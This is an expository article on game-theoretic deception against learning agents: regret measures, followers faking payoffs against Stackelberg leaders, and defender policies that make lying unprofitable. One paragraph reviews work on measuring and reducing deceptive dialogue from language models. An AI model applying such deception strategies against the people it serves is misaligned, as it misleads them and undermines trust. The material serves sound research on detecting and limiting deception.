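# Learning against deceivers in repeated games: what deception costs a learner and how to limit it

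## Who learns, who deceives, and how the loss is measured

A player who learns from an opponent's behaviour gives that opponent a way to mislead them. A pool shark, for example, loses a few games on purpose so that a stranger concludes he plays badly, then starts playing well once they are playing for money. Past play is usually a fair guide to future play, but it misleads the stranger here because the shark knows the stranger is relying on it.

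Game theorists and computer scientists have studied versions of this problem in auctions, spam filtering, pricing and airport security. Each setting has a *learner*, who adjusts its play to what it observes of the other party, and a *deceiver*, who shapes those observations for its own gain. (Papers often call the deceiver the optimizer, the strategic follower or the non-myopic agent.) The main questions are how much a deceiver can gain against a given learning rule, and how much the learner loses by limiting that gain.

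### The game

The standard model is a *repeated game*, in which the same parties play the same one-round game many times and each sees what happened in earlier rounds. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-round game small enough to introduce most of the terms. A defender has one guard and two targets, A and B, and an attacker picks one target. In each cell, the first number is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

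| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B. A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing actions at random, such as guarding A with probability 3/4. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest average payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If the defender guards each target half the time, the attacker's best response is to attack A, which yields 3/2 on average, compared with 1/2 for B.

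Suppose the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker learns these probabilities before choosing a target, but not where the guard will stand that day. The defender is then the *leader* and the attacker the *follower*. The defender does best by guarding A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 3/4 from either target. By convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, because the leader could break them by guarding A slightly less often. The attacker therefore chooses A, and the defender loses 1/4 a round on average. The defender's *Stackelberg value* is thus −1/4. This value is the most a leader can get per round, on average, by committing to a fixed, possibly randomized, strategy against a follower who best responds.

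To find this mix, the defender has to know what the targets are worth to the attacker. A *type* is a full set of payoffs that a player might have, and only the player knows its own type. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's type can play the *maximin strategy*, the one with the best guaranteed payoff whatever the other player does. In this game it is the even split, which guarantees −1/2. Knowing the attacker's type is therefore worth 1/4 a round to the defender.

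### Two ways to mislead a learner

In one situation the learner leads. The defender tries different mixes, watches which target the attacker picks, infers the attacker's payoffs from those choices and commits to a mix based on them. The attacker can mislead the defender by responding as if it had other payoffs. If it acts as though A were worth only 1, the defender settles on the even split and loses 1/2 a round instead of 1/4. Gan and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps up the act cannot be distinguished from an honest attacker of the type it imitates.

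In the other situation the learner responds. The game is the same, but the defender now knows all the payoffs, and the attacker is a learner who never sees the mix and has to predict the guard's position from where the guard has stood before. A natural rule is to attack whichever target would have given the highest total payoff so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that this rule is optimal when every round is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. But a defender who knows the rule can work out each attack in advance and send the guard there, so no attack ever succeeds. If the attacker breaks ties towards A, the guard's positions repeat the cycle A, B, A, A. The guard is at A in three rounds out of four, exactly as often as under the Stackelberg mix, but the order alone raises the defender's payoff from −1/4 to 0 a round.

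The "Stackelberg value" is the learner's own target payoff when the learner leads, but it is the deceiver's payoff when the learner responds. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild assumptions a deceiver can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any learner that does about as well as its best single action in hindsight. The deceiver only has to play one fixed mix of actions throughout, which is why *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) treats the value as the natural benchmark. If the responding learner uses a good learning rule, the deceiver cannot earn more than this value by varying its play over time. A theorem that some party "attains the Stackelberg value" is therefore good news for a leading learner, but for a responding learner it means only that the deceiver gets the least it could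 have expected.

### Three kinds of regret

Researchers measure a learner's loss as *regret*, the gap between what the learner earned and what it would have earned under some comparison plan. Three such plans are relevant here. In round t, the learner takes action xₜ, the other party takes action yₜ, and the learner's payoff is u(xₜ, yₜ). Each measure of regret is the total in the right-hand column minus the learner's actual earnings, Σ u(xₜ, yₜ).

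| Measure | Comparison total |
|---|---|
| External regret | the largest Σ u(x, yₜ) over single actions x |
| Swap regret | the largest Σ u(f(xₜ), yₜ) over rules f that replace each action by a fixed alternative |
| Stackelberg regret | the largest Σ u(x, best response to x) over commitments x |

A learner has "no regret" in one of these senses if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on.

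A five-round example shows how the first two differ. The attacker now has a third option, staying away, which earns 0. The guard stands at A for four rounds and at B in the fifth. The attacker hits B four times, earning 1 each time, and then stays away.

| Plan | Rounds 1–4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker did | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Always attack A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always attack B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
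| Always stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every B, replace staying away by A | 4 | 3 | 7 |

No single action beats 4, so external regret is zero. Swap regret is 3, because the attacker behaved differently in the fifth round and chose badly there. (The attacker who chased running totals does poorly on both counts: after five rounds of A, B, A, A, A it has earned nothing, with an external regret of 4 and a swap regret of 7.)

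A deceiver can exploit a responding learner that has no external regret but still has swap regret. External regret is calculated over all rounds together, so good early results can offset bad later ones. Deng and colleagues showed that in some games a deceiver can beat its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round against a mean-based learner, meaning one that almost always plays an action whose total past payoff is at or near the highest. Many standard algorithms with no external regret are mean-based. Against a learner with no swap regret, the deceiver's excess per round vanishes. Hartline's explanation is that a mean-based learner keeps using totals built up during the deceiver's first phase, while a learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for each action it plays and starts collecting new evidence when it switches.

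Swap regret measures the learner's loss, not the deceiver's gain. Hartline gives a game in which the learner's payoffs from its two actions differ by at most a tiny amount ε, while the deceiver's payoff depends heavily on which one the learner picks. With ε at 0.01, a regret of 0.005 a round is enough to let the deceiver earn 0.5 a round, even though its Stackelberg value is 0. The Stackelberg value caps the deceiver's earnings in the limit, but the deceiver may still earn well above it when the learner's regret is merely small.

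External and swap regret both hold the other side's moves fixed. This is the wrong comparison for a learner who leads, because a different commitment would have drawn a different response. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) defined Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed classifier for the same people, "who would have responded differently". *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea for general games and resolves the follower's ties in the leader's favour, which makes the benchmark as demanding as possible.

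The choice of regret measure can determine what a learner does. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, give an example with two spam filters. Once senders have adapted their mail to the filter in use, the first filter errs on 20% of messages and the second on 25%, so the first is the better commitment. But the second would err on only 5% of the mail written to get past the first. A learner that stays with the first filter therefore has an external regret of 0.15 per message, and an algorithm designed to remove external regret will move it towards the second. There it has no external regret, but its Stackelberg regret is 0.05 per message. In this example, every sequence of choices that keeps one regret low makes the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

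Stackelberg regret is the right measure for a leading learner, but the learner cannot compute it from its own records, because the benchmark depends on the follower's true payoffs. A defender who has come to believe that both targets are worth 1 to the attacker will calculate that −1/2 is the best it could have done and that its regret is zero, when its regret is actually 1/4 per round. The theorems use the regret that an outside analyst who knows both sets of payoffs would compute.

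The term "Stackelberg regret" can be misleading. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) uses it for how far the party steering a responding learner falls short of its own Stackelberg value, so a low figure in that paper means the steering went well.

### What counts as deception

Regret measures a loss but does not show whether anyone was deceived, and researchers disagree about what counts as deception. *Towards a theory of deception* (Jehiel and Ettinger, 2005) describes it as choosing actions to induce mistaken inferences and then exploit them. People did this in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), where human senders reported to receivers over twenty periods, one of which counted for more than the rest. Senders who stood to gain from the receivers' mistakes often told the truth until the key period and then lied, and they did so much more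 often than the standard equilibrium analysis predicts.

Measuring deception requires a baseline of honest play. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines honest play as a fixed mixed strategy that the other side knows. The best honest strategy then earns exactly the Stackelberg value, and the "deception bonus" is whatever the best changing sequence earns beyond that. Randomizing is not deceptive under this definition. A guard who follows an announced 3/4–1/4 mix is unpredictable on any given day, but the attacker has no false beliefs about the mix.

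Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, judge deception by its effect on the listener. A speaker sends messages, and a listener updates its beliefs and acts on them. The speaker is deceptive if the listener ends up with less reward than it would have had by acting on its prior beliefs, altruistic if the listener ends up with more, and neutral if there is no difference. The reward can cover the accuracy of the listener's beliefs as well as practical results. This definition can count true but misleading statements as deceptive, which a test of literal truth would not. In a study with 50 users, a measure combining both kinds of loss (belief and task regret) correlated with people's ratings of deceptiveness at 0.70 for a house sale, but only at 0.37 for nutrition advice.

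Both definitions count the pool shark as deceptive, but they differ on the attacker who fakes its type. That attacker follows one consistent rule, so there is no switch of the kind Ahmadi and colleagues set out to model, and they class faked payoffs as a separate kind of deception. Under the regret definition, the classification depends on what the defender believed beforehand. The lie leads the defender to the even split and a payoff of −1/2. A defender who would have played the even split anyway has lost nothing, so the liar counts as neutral. A defender who had started with the opposite mistake, guarding B three quarters of the time, would have lost 3/4 a round to attacks on A. The same lie raises that defender's payoff, so the liar counts as altruistic. These labels are hard to accept, given that the truth would have brought the defender −1/4 in every case.

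Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, avoids the difficulty by giving prior beliefs no special standing. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. More exactly, the beliefs it produces must be a mixture of the beliefs the other message would have produced and beliefs that rule out the truth. The faking attacker is deceptive by this definition if its responses are treated as a report of its type, because it could have reported honestly. Sobel also distinguishes deception from lying, which depends only on the accepted meaning of words, and from damage, which depends on the consequences. A drawback of the definition is that it again counts some randomizing as deception. A poker player who sometimes bets on a weak hand is deceiving in Sobel's sense even if the opponent knows exactly how often this happens, whereas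 Ahmadi and colleagues would call the player only unpredictable.

Later work on language models kept the listener's prior beliefs as the baseline but changed how movement away from them is scored. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the regret measure that adds up how far a listener's beliefs move during a conversation. They objected that it scores a move towards the truth the same as a move away from it. Their replacement measures the increase in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.788, compared with 0.738 for the regret measure. That difference is modest given that only 60 dialogues were rated, so their objection is a stronger reason to prefer the new measure than the correlations are.

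In repeated games against a learner who responds, the fixed-strategy benchmark is enough, since it requires only payoffs and a learning rule, not an account of anyone's beliefs. When the learner leads, Stackelberg regret provides the useful comparison, with the payoff that truthful play would have brought.

### What a designer has to settle first

The results that apply to a learner depend on what each player commits to. Haghtalab and colleagues have the learner fix its whole learning rule before play starts and assume the follower knows the rule and plans around it. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) does the same and lets the follower keep its own plan secret. These assumptions are cautious, and a learner that does well under them does not need to keep its rule hidden.

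A designer also has to specify what the learner does not know. A leading learner typically knows its own payoffs but not the follower's, while the follower knows both. A responding learner may know every payoff in the game and still be vulnerable to deception, because it does not know the other side's next move.

Players also differ in patience. A *myopic* player maximizes the current round's payoff, while a *patient* one gives up payoff now to gain later. Patience is usually expressed as a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, with a payoff t rounds away multiplied by γᵗ. A low γ can represent a preference for the present or the chance that the player will soon leave the game. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) observes that several earlier methods for leading learners assumed a myopic follower, and that the guarantees of Haghtalab and colleagues require a follower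 who discounts the future more heavily than the leader does. Neither assumption is safe against an opponent that expects to stay in the game as long as the learner.

In the model of Güçlü and colleagues, the follower loses utility in proportion to the square of its departure from the myopic best response, and gains utility as the leader's estimate of its type moves towards the one it prefers. That preferred estimate differs from the truth for every type except zero, so the follower nearly always has some incentive to lie. A *manipulation budget* caps its total departure. More manipulation is not always worse for the leader. In one example, the leader's estimates are biased to begin with, and a follower with a small budget partly corrects them while trying to pull them towards its preferred estimate, though larger budgets do hurt the leader.

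Whether an attacker gains by lying depends on both what it gives up now and how much it values later rounds, as the guard game shows. Suppose the defender settles its beliefs after a single test, with the guard at A 60% of the time. The attacker's honest response is to attack A, worth 1.2. To pass for a type that values both targets equally, it has to attack B, worth 0.6. It loses 0.6 once by lying, then earns 3/2 a round instead of 3/4. It gains overall whenever γ is above 4/9, so even an attacker that values the next round half as much as the current one will lie. To get honest responses from such an attacker, the defender has to increase the loss from lying or delay the gain.

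## Deceiving a learner by acting as if one had other payoffs

A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can learn about them by trial and error. In the guard game, the defender knows that the attacker will go to B if the guard is always at A, and to A if the guard is never there. The attacker switches targets at some probability between these extremes, and the defender's best commitment is to guard A exactly that often. The defender can find this probability by binary search, repeatedly committing to the midpoint of the remaining range and discarding the half that the attacker's choice rules out.

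The table shows this search against two attackers. Both value A at 3 and B at 1, but the second responds as if each target were worth 1.

| Trial | Honest: guard at A | Honest: attacks | Pretending: guard at A | Pretending: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | A | 1/2 | A |
| 2 | 3/4 | A | 3/4 | B |
| 3 | 7/8 | B | 5/8 | B |
| 4 | 13/16 | B | 9/16 | B |
| 5 | 25/32 | B | 17/32 | B |

The search closes in on 3/4 against the honest attacker and on 1/2 against the pretender.

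Larger games work the same way but take longer. The leader's possible commitments divide into regions, one for each follower response, with flat boundaries along which the follower is indifferent between two actions. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) locates the boundaries by binary search between commitments that drew different responses. Once the leader knows the regions, it can find the best commitment in each by linear programming and choose the best of those. The number of trials stays manageable if either player has few actions. If both have many, it can grow exponentially, and no algorithm avoids this.

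This method assumes that the follower always gives its true best response. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) makes the same assumption for a leader who meets a follower of a randomly drawn type in each round. The assumption is reasonable if each follower appears only once, because it has no later rounds in which to profit from a lie, but a follower who stays in the game may profit from one.

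### The best lie in a security game

Pretending that A is worth 1 doubles the attacker's payoff, and other lies yield less. If the attacker acts as though A were worth v and B were worth 1, the defender ends up guarding A with probability v/(v + 1).

| Claimed value of A | Guard at A | Target attacked | Defender's payoff | Attacker's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | 3/4 | A | −1/4 | 3/4 |
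| 2 | 2/3 | A | −1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | A | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | B | −1/3 | 1/3 |

As the claimed value falls towards 1, the guard spends less time at A, which is what the attacker wants. If the claimed value is below 1, the defender guards B more than A. The type that the attacker is imitating would then break the tie in the defender's favour by attacking B, so the attacker must do so too to keep up the deception. The best claim makes the game look zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

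Gan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers security games with any number of targets and too few guards to protect them all, in which the attacker always prefers an attack to succeed and the defender always prefers it to fail. If the attacker can pass for any type that prefers successful attacks, it has an optimal lie that leads the defender to play a maximin strategy. If the maximin strategy also guards every target some of the time and none of them all of the time, then every optimal lie leads the defender to play it, and posing as a zero-sum opponent is one such lie.

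The defender can secure its maximin payoff against any type, so it never settles on a commitment that it expects to yield less. Whichever target the attacker chooses must therefore have enough protection to give the defender at least that payoff. This sets a minimum level of protection for each target, which the attacker cannot lower by lying. A maximin strategy puts every target at its minimum at the same time, so the attacker can choose the one it likes best. In the guard game the minimum is 1/2 for both targets, and the attacker picks A.

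The defender could have calculated this strategy from its own payoffs, without observing the attacker. So in these games, a defender who assumes a strategic attacker's responses are truthful gains nothing by learning from them. Some prior knowledge of the attacker doesn't help either, as long as the defender can't rule out a zero-sum opponent.

The theorem leaves out what both sides lose during the search, because the search is short and the players then repeat the outcome many times. This is a fair approximation in the guard game. Over a search of ten trials, the pretender earns 2 less in total than an honest attacker would. It then earns 3/4 more in every round, so it recovers this loss within three rounds after the search ends.

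Gan and colleagues also assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence forever, even if its true best response would give it a higher payoff, because a change in behaviour would reveal the deception. In the guard game the attacker loses nothing by this, because the type it is imitating is indifferent between the targets against the even split, so it can attack A without breaking the pretence. But the deception depends on that indifference, and a defender can exploit this by fixing in advance how it will treat each apparent type.

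The size of the loss depends on which types the defender considers possible. Gan and colleagues simulated random games with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 possible attacker types, and compared the defender's payoff with its payoff against an honest attacker. The loss from ignoring deception was marginal when the types were randomly generated, but large when they always included the zero-sum, or purely hostile, type. Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, also found significant losses experimentally. A defender is therefore much safer with independent evidence that the attacker is not purely hostile, but pure hostility is often the natural assumption in security settings.

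### Lying in other games

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) covers games of any kind in which the follower can imitate only the types on a finite list. Poachers, for example, may differ in which animals they hunt. The follower can check each type on the list and imitate the one that gives it the best outcome.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower claim any payoffs. One of its examples amounts to dividing a dollar. The leader commits to keeping a share, and the follower either accepts the rest or takes an outside option, which leaves the leader with nothing. If the outside option is worth 0.10 and the follower acts accordingly, the leader keeps 0.90 and the follower accepts 0.10. If the follower instead acts as though the option were worth 0.99, the leader offers 0.99 and keeps 0.01.

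Birmpas and colleagues found that a follower can bring about an outcome by lying if, and only if, that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The leader will not settle for less, since it can guarantee that much against anyone. To get an outcome that meets this condition, the follower acts as though it would respond to more tempting commitments in a way that hurts the leader, so that the outcome the follower wants looks like the leader's best option. To find the best lie, the follower solves a linear program for each of its own actions, finding the commitment that makes that action most profitable for the follower while leaving the leader with at least its maximin payoff.

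The follower also has to make its responses look like those of a real type. Real payoffs produce response regions with flat boundaries, so a leader who mapped the responses could detect a follower that gave the desired response to one exact commitment and the most harmful response to every other. Birmpas and colleagues showed how to construct a complete fake payoff matrix that avoids this problem in polynomial time.

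Suppose the follower wants the leader to commit to x, and plans to respond with action j. In the simplest case, the leader's payoff at this outcome is at least what it could guarantee if the follower never played j. For every action other than j, the follower claims the exact opposite of the leader's payoff. For j, its claimed payoff against any commitment y is

−uᴸ(y, k) + c · [uᴸ(x, j) − uᴸ(y, j)],

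where uᴸ is the leader's payoff, k is the action other than j that would hurt the leader most at x, and c is a positive constant. The bracket is negative whenever the leader would earn more from j at y than at x. The follower then appears to prefer k to j, so the leader cannot get j on better terms than the follower intends.

The leader might still be indifferent between several commitments and choose one that is worse for the follower. In the dollar example, if the follower claimed an outside option of exactly 1, the leader would get nothing whatever it offered, so it would have no reason to offer the whole dollar. If the follower claimed 0.99 instead, the leader could keep 0.01 by offering 0.99. In almost all games, the follower can break the leader's indifference in a similar way by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of payoff. Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation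 against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, extended the analysis to games played over several moves and found that the best lie can be computed efficiently there too.

Outside security games, the follower's best lie may leave the leader with more than its maximin payoff, and may even help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can gain from a lie. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too and each gets 1. Suppose instead that the follower acts as if it prefers to cooperate when the leader is certain to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. The leader then commits to cooperating, and both get 3. By the rule of Birmpas and colleagues, no other lie would earn the follower more.

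Keeping up the pretence is much harder here than in the guard game, because the follower could earn 5 instead of 3 in any round by defecting. It is therefore a strong assumption that the follower will never defect.

### What the deceiver has to know

The followers described so far know the leader's payoffs. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, showed that a follower who does not know them can learn them by lying repeatedly. The follower reports invented payoffs, sees how the leader commits in response, and tries again under a new identity. For example, if it claims to prefer action j whatever the leader does, the leader will commit to its own best reply to j, and the follower learns what that reply is. The follower can work out its best lie from such responses, using a number of reports that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

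This works only if the leader treats each report as coming from a different follower. That is plausible for a website where anyone can open several accounts, but less so for a defender who faces a single known adversary. Keeping its payoffs secret may therefore protect the defender, but the website shouldn't count on secrecy.

### Leaders with no model of the follower

A leader who doesn't try to infer the follower's payoffs can also be vulnerable. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) studies a leader who uses a *bandit algorithm*, which tries different actions, records the reward from each, and gradually concentrates on whichever has given the best rewards. Each round, the leader plays a single action rather than a mix, and the follower sees it before responding. In the example below, the first number in each cell is the leader's average reward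 and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a₁ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays a₂ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower responds to both of the leader's actions with b₁. The leader finds that it gets 0.3 from a₁ and 0.2 from a₂, so it settles on a₁, and the follower gets 0.1. A manipulative follower responds to a₁ with b₂ instead. The leader now gets 0.1 from a₁, so it settles on a₂, and the follower gets 1.

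The follower loses little by this deception. It gives up 0.05 each time the leader tries a₁, which happens less and less often. Once the leader has settled on a₂, the follower's response is its true best response, so it has no incentive to change. The leader also sees nothing wrong in its records, because a₂ has given it a higher payoff than a₁, even though its Stackelberg regret is 0.1 per round.

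Yu and Chen give a procedure for finding the best manipulation of this kind:

1. Take the pair of actions that pays the follower most.
2. Plan to give the desired response to the leader's action in that pair, and the response that hurts the leader most to each of its other actions.
3. Check whether the leader would then earn more from the desired action than from any other. If it would, use the plan. If not, discard the pair and move on to the next best.

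The logic is the same as in Birmpas and colleagues' rule, except that the leader does not randomize. Yu and Chen also adapted the procedure for a follower who has to learn both players' rewards from noisy observations during play. In simulations with five actions on each side and random rewards between 0 and 1, manipulation raised the follower's average reward by about 0.22 when it knew all the rewards in advance, and by about 0.3 when it had to learn them. These figures come from a few synthetic experiments, so they are weak evidence of how large the gain would be in other games.

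If the follower sees only its own rewards, Yu and Chen conclude that it should respond honestly, because it doesn't know which responses would mislead the leader. This may be too optimistic. The leader's choices reveal something about its rewards, as the fake-identity method of Chen and colleagues shows, and a patient follower might be able to use that information. Even an honest follower gives the leader misleading feedback by accident while it is still learning its own best responses. Yu and Chen show that when both sides use a standard bandit algorithm, the leader's total loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They prevent this by making the leader explore more.

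Some players deceive others by misinforming their own software. Advertisers, for instance, often enter their valuations into a program that learns to bid for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses such users' incentives. In one example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output, and each has a unit cost of 1/2. If both report their costs truthfully to their own programs, each earns 1/36 a round. If one firm reports 3/8 instead, its program produces more, the rival's program learns to produce less, and the lying firm earns 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive to lie, and when each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both report 2/5 and earn only 1/50.

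### When lying does not pay

Gan and colleagues point out that a follower has no reason to lie if its interests coincide with the leader's. The leader's best commitment is then also best for the follower, and false information could only make the leader's choice worse.

Lying also gains the follower nothing if its interests and the leader's are completely opposed. In a zero-sum game, an honest follower already holds the leader to its maximin payoff, and no lie can push the leader any lower. An attacker who values both targets at 1 therefore does best by responding honestly, even though other attackers want to imitate it. Lying helps the follower only between these two extremes, when some outcome would be better for it than the honest one and would still give the leader at least its maximin payoff.

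Even then, a lie can lose the deceiver more than it gains. In repeated pricing, lying can be profitable or unprofitable. Suppose a buyer values a product at 8, 35 or 96, with equal probability, and the seller doesn't know which. The best constant price is 96, which earns the seller 32 a round on average. The seller could try to earn more by learning the buyer's value and adjusting the price, but a patient buyer would take this into account when deciding whether to accept. If the buyer's value is fixed and the buyer is as patient as the seller, no pricing policy beats the best constant price, a result that *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* calls the "No Learning Theorem".

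A small change to the example reverses the result. If the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, its best fixed policy is to randomize between 22 and 61 with an average price of 35, which earns 23⅓ a round. Over two rounds it can do better by charging 61 first, then charging 61 again if the buyer accepts and randomizing as before if not. A buyer with a value of 96 accepts both times, because refusing the first offer would give up 35 in the first round to save 26 on average in the second. The seller earns 26⅙ a round.

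The paper argues that pricing is the exception. In randomly generated games, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, if play lasts long enough. This does not contradict the result of Gan and colleagues, whose defender always plays the best commitment against whatever type it has inferred. The leader in these random games knows how likely each type is, aims for a good average payoff, and commits before play begins to how it will use each response.

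## Fixing in advance how the learner will use what it is told

In the guard game, the attacker lies because it can predict how the defender will respond to each lie: the defender plays the best commitment against whatever type the attacker imitates. The defender can change this by adopting a *reporting policy*, a rule fixed in advance for what it will do if it comes to believe the attacker is a given type. Gan and colleagues simplify the learning phase to a single step in which the attacker "reports" a type, true or false. The defender announces its policy first, and the attacker then reports whichever type leads to the outcome it likes best.

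A policy assigns each report a mixed strategy for the guards and a target for the attacker. The target must be one of the reported type's best responses to that strategy. If that type is indifferent between several targets, the defender can break the tie by guarding one of them slightly less.

### Making the lie unprofitable

Suppose the attacker has one of two types, (3, 1) or (1, 1), where the numbers are the values of A and B. Adding 1 to all the defender's payoffs gives it 1 for stopping an attack and 0 for failing to, so its average payoff is the probability that the guard is at the target under attack. Against an honest attacker, the defender averages 3/4 if the type is (3, 1) and 1/2 if it is (1, 1).

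A defender who always plays the learned optimum gets only 1/2 from either type, because type (3, 1) poses as type (1, 1) and attacks A. To prevent this, Gan and colleagues propose answering the report (1, 1) with slightly less protection for B. The guard stands at A 50% of the time and at B 49%, and is off duty 1%. A real (1, 1) attacker now strictly prefers B, so an imitator has to attack B too.

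| True type | Report | Guard at A, B | Target attacked | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.75, 0.25 | A | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50, 0.49 | B | 1 × 0.51 = 0.51 | 0.49 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50, 0.49 | B | 1 × 0.51 = 0.51 | 0.49 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.75, 0.25 | A | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both types now do best by telling the truth. The defender gives up 0.01 a round against type (1, 1) and gains 0.25 against type (3, 1).

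### Scoring a policy

A defender who has no idea how likely each type is might compare policies by their worst-case payoff. The new policy is worse by that standard, because its worst case is 0.49, while ignoring deception guarantees 0.50. No policy can have a worst case above 1/2, because the zero-sum type, (1, 1), can hold the defender to the maximin payoff of 1/2 or less by reporting honestly, and would lie only if lying reduced the defender's payoff further. Ignoring deception therefore has the best possible worst case.

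Gan and colleagues instead measure each payoff against what an honest attacker of the same type would have left the defender. The *efficiency* of a policy π is

min over types θ of u(π, θ) / û(θ),

where u(π, θ) is the defender's payoff when an attacker of type θ makes its best report, and û(θ) is its payoff when such an attacker is honest and the defender plays the best commitment. Ignoring deception has an efficiency of 2/3, the smaller of 0.50/0.75 and 0.50/0.50. The new policy has an efficiency of 0.98, the smaller of 0.75/0.75 and 0.49/0.50.

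Efficiency never exceeds 1 because of the type that gives the defender the most when it reports honestly. Whatever type it claims to be, the defender gets at most the claimed type's honest value, which is no higher than the real type's honest value.

A ratio like this makes sense only if payoffs are non-negative, which is why the example adds 1 to them. But the size of the shift affects the score. With a shift of 2, ignoring deception would have an efficiency of 6/7 in the same game. The shift can also reverse a ranking. A policy that gets 0.50 out of a possible 0.75 scores higher than one that gets 0.30 out of 0.50, but if every payoff rises by 1, the second policy scores higher (1.30/1.50 against 1.50/1.75). A designer should therefore choose a meaningful zero point, such as the payoff from losing the most valuable target.

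### Finding the best policy for a list of types

If the possible types form a finite list, Gan and colleagues can find the most efficient policy for a security game in polynomial time. Their algorithm tests whether any policy reaches a given efficiency ξ, and a binary search between 0 and 1 finds the highest ξ that passes. Each test builds a candidate policy:

1. Calculate what each type would leave the defender if it were honest, and sort the types from the highest value to the lowest.
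2. Take the types in that order. For each target, find the lowest coverage (the probability that a guard is there) that meets two conditions. An attack there must give the defender at least ξ times the current type's honest value, and no type already dealt with may gain by making this report and attacking there.
3. Find the target that the current type would attack at these coverages, and assign it that target. If any coverage is higher than in the best commitment against an honest attacker of this type, reduce it to that level, so that there are enough guards.
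4. Once every type has an outcome, calculate the policy's efficiency. If it is below ξ, no policy reaches ξ.

Attackers want low coverage, so the second step makes honesty as rewarding as the conditions allow. It only prevents lies by types earlier in the order, but lies by later types do no harm. If a later type imitates an earlier one, the defender still gets at least ξ times the earlier type's honest value, and that honest value is at least as high as the later type's. When the test succeeds, later types also have no reason to lie, because every type's best report is the truth.

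With ξ = 1 in the guard game, type (3, 1) comes first and gets its usual outcome, an attack on A with the guard there 3/4 of the time. For the report (1, 1), the defender needs a coverage of 1/2 at the target under attack. Deterring type (3, 1) from making this report would take a coverage of 3/4 at A but only 1/4 at B. The lowest acceptable coverages are therefore 3/4 at A and 1/2 at B, and type (1, 1) would choose B. Reducing the coverage at A to 1/2 gives the even split with an attack on B, and the efficiency is 1. The mix of 0.50 and 0.49 is the same policy with a visible margin to break the tie, and a smaller margin would bring the efficiency closer to 1.

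The algorithm took about eight minutes for 5,000 types and 500 targets, not counting the time to find the best commitment against each honest type.

The defender does worse if the attacker might also be of type (1, 3), which values B as much as type (3, 1) values A. A real (1, 1) attacker goes to the target with less coverage, which a single guard can cover at most half the time. By imitating that attacker, type (3, 1) can get 3/2 if the target is A, and type (1, 3) can get 3/2 if it is B. Making honesty worth 3/2 to either type would cut the defender's own payoff to 1/2. The best efficiency is therefore 2/3, no higher than if the defender ignored deception.

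Randomizing over outcomes helps here. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* found that in a similar example with three types of poacher, it raises the defender's average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3. Suppose the defender answers the report (1, 1) with the even split, then tosses a coin to decide which target to guard very slightly less. A (3, 1) attacker who makes this report has to attack A half the time and B half the time, so it expects 1 instead of 3/2. The defender can offer it the same payoff for reporting (3, 1) by guarding A only 2/3 of the time. The defender then gets 2/3 out of a possible 3/4 against this type, and likewise against type (1, 3), so the efficiency rises to 8/9.

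### When there is no list of types

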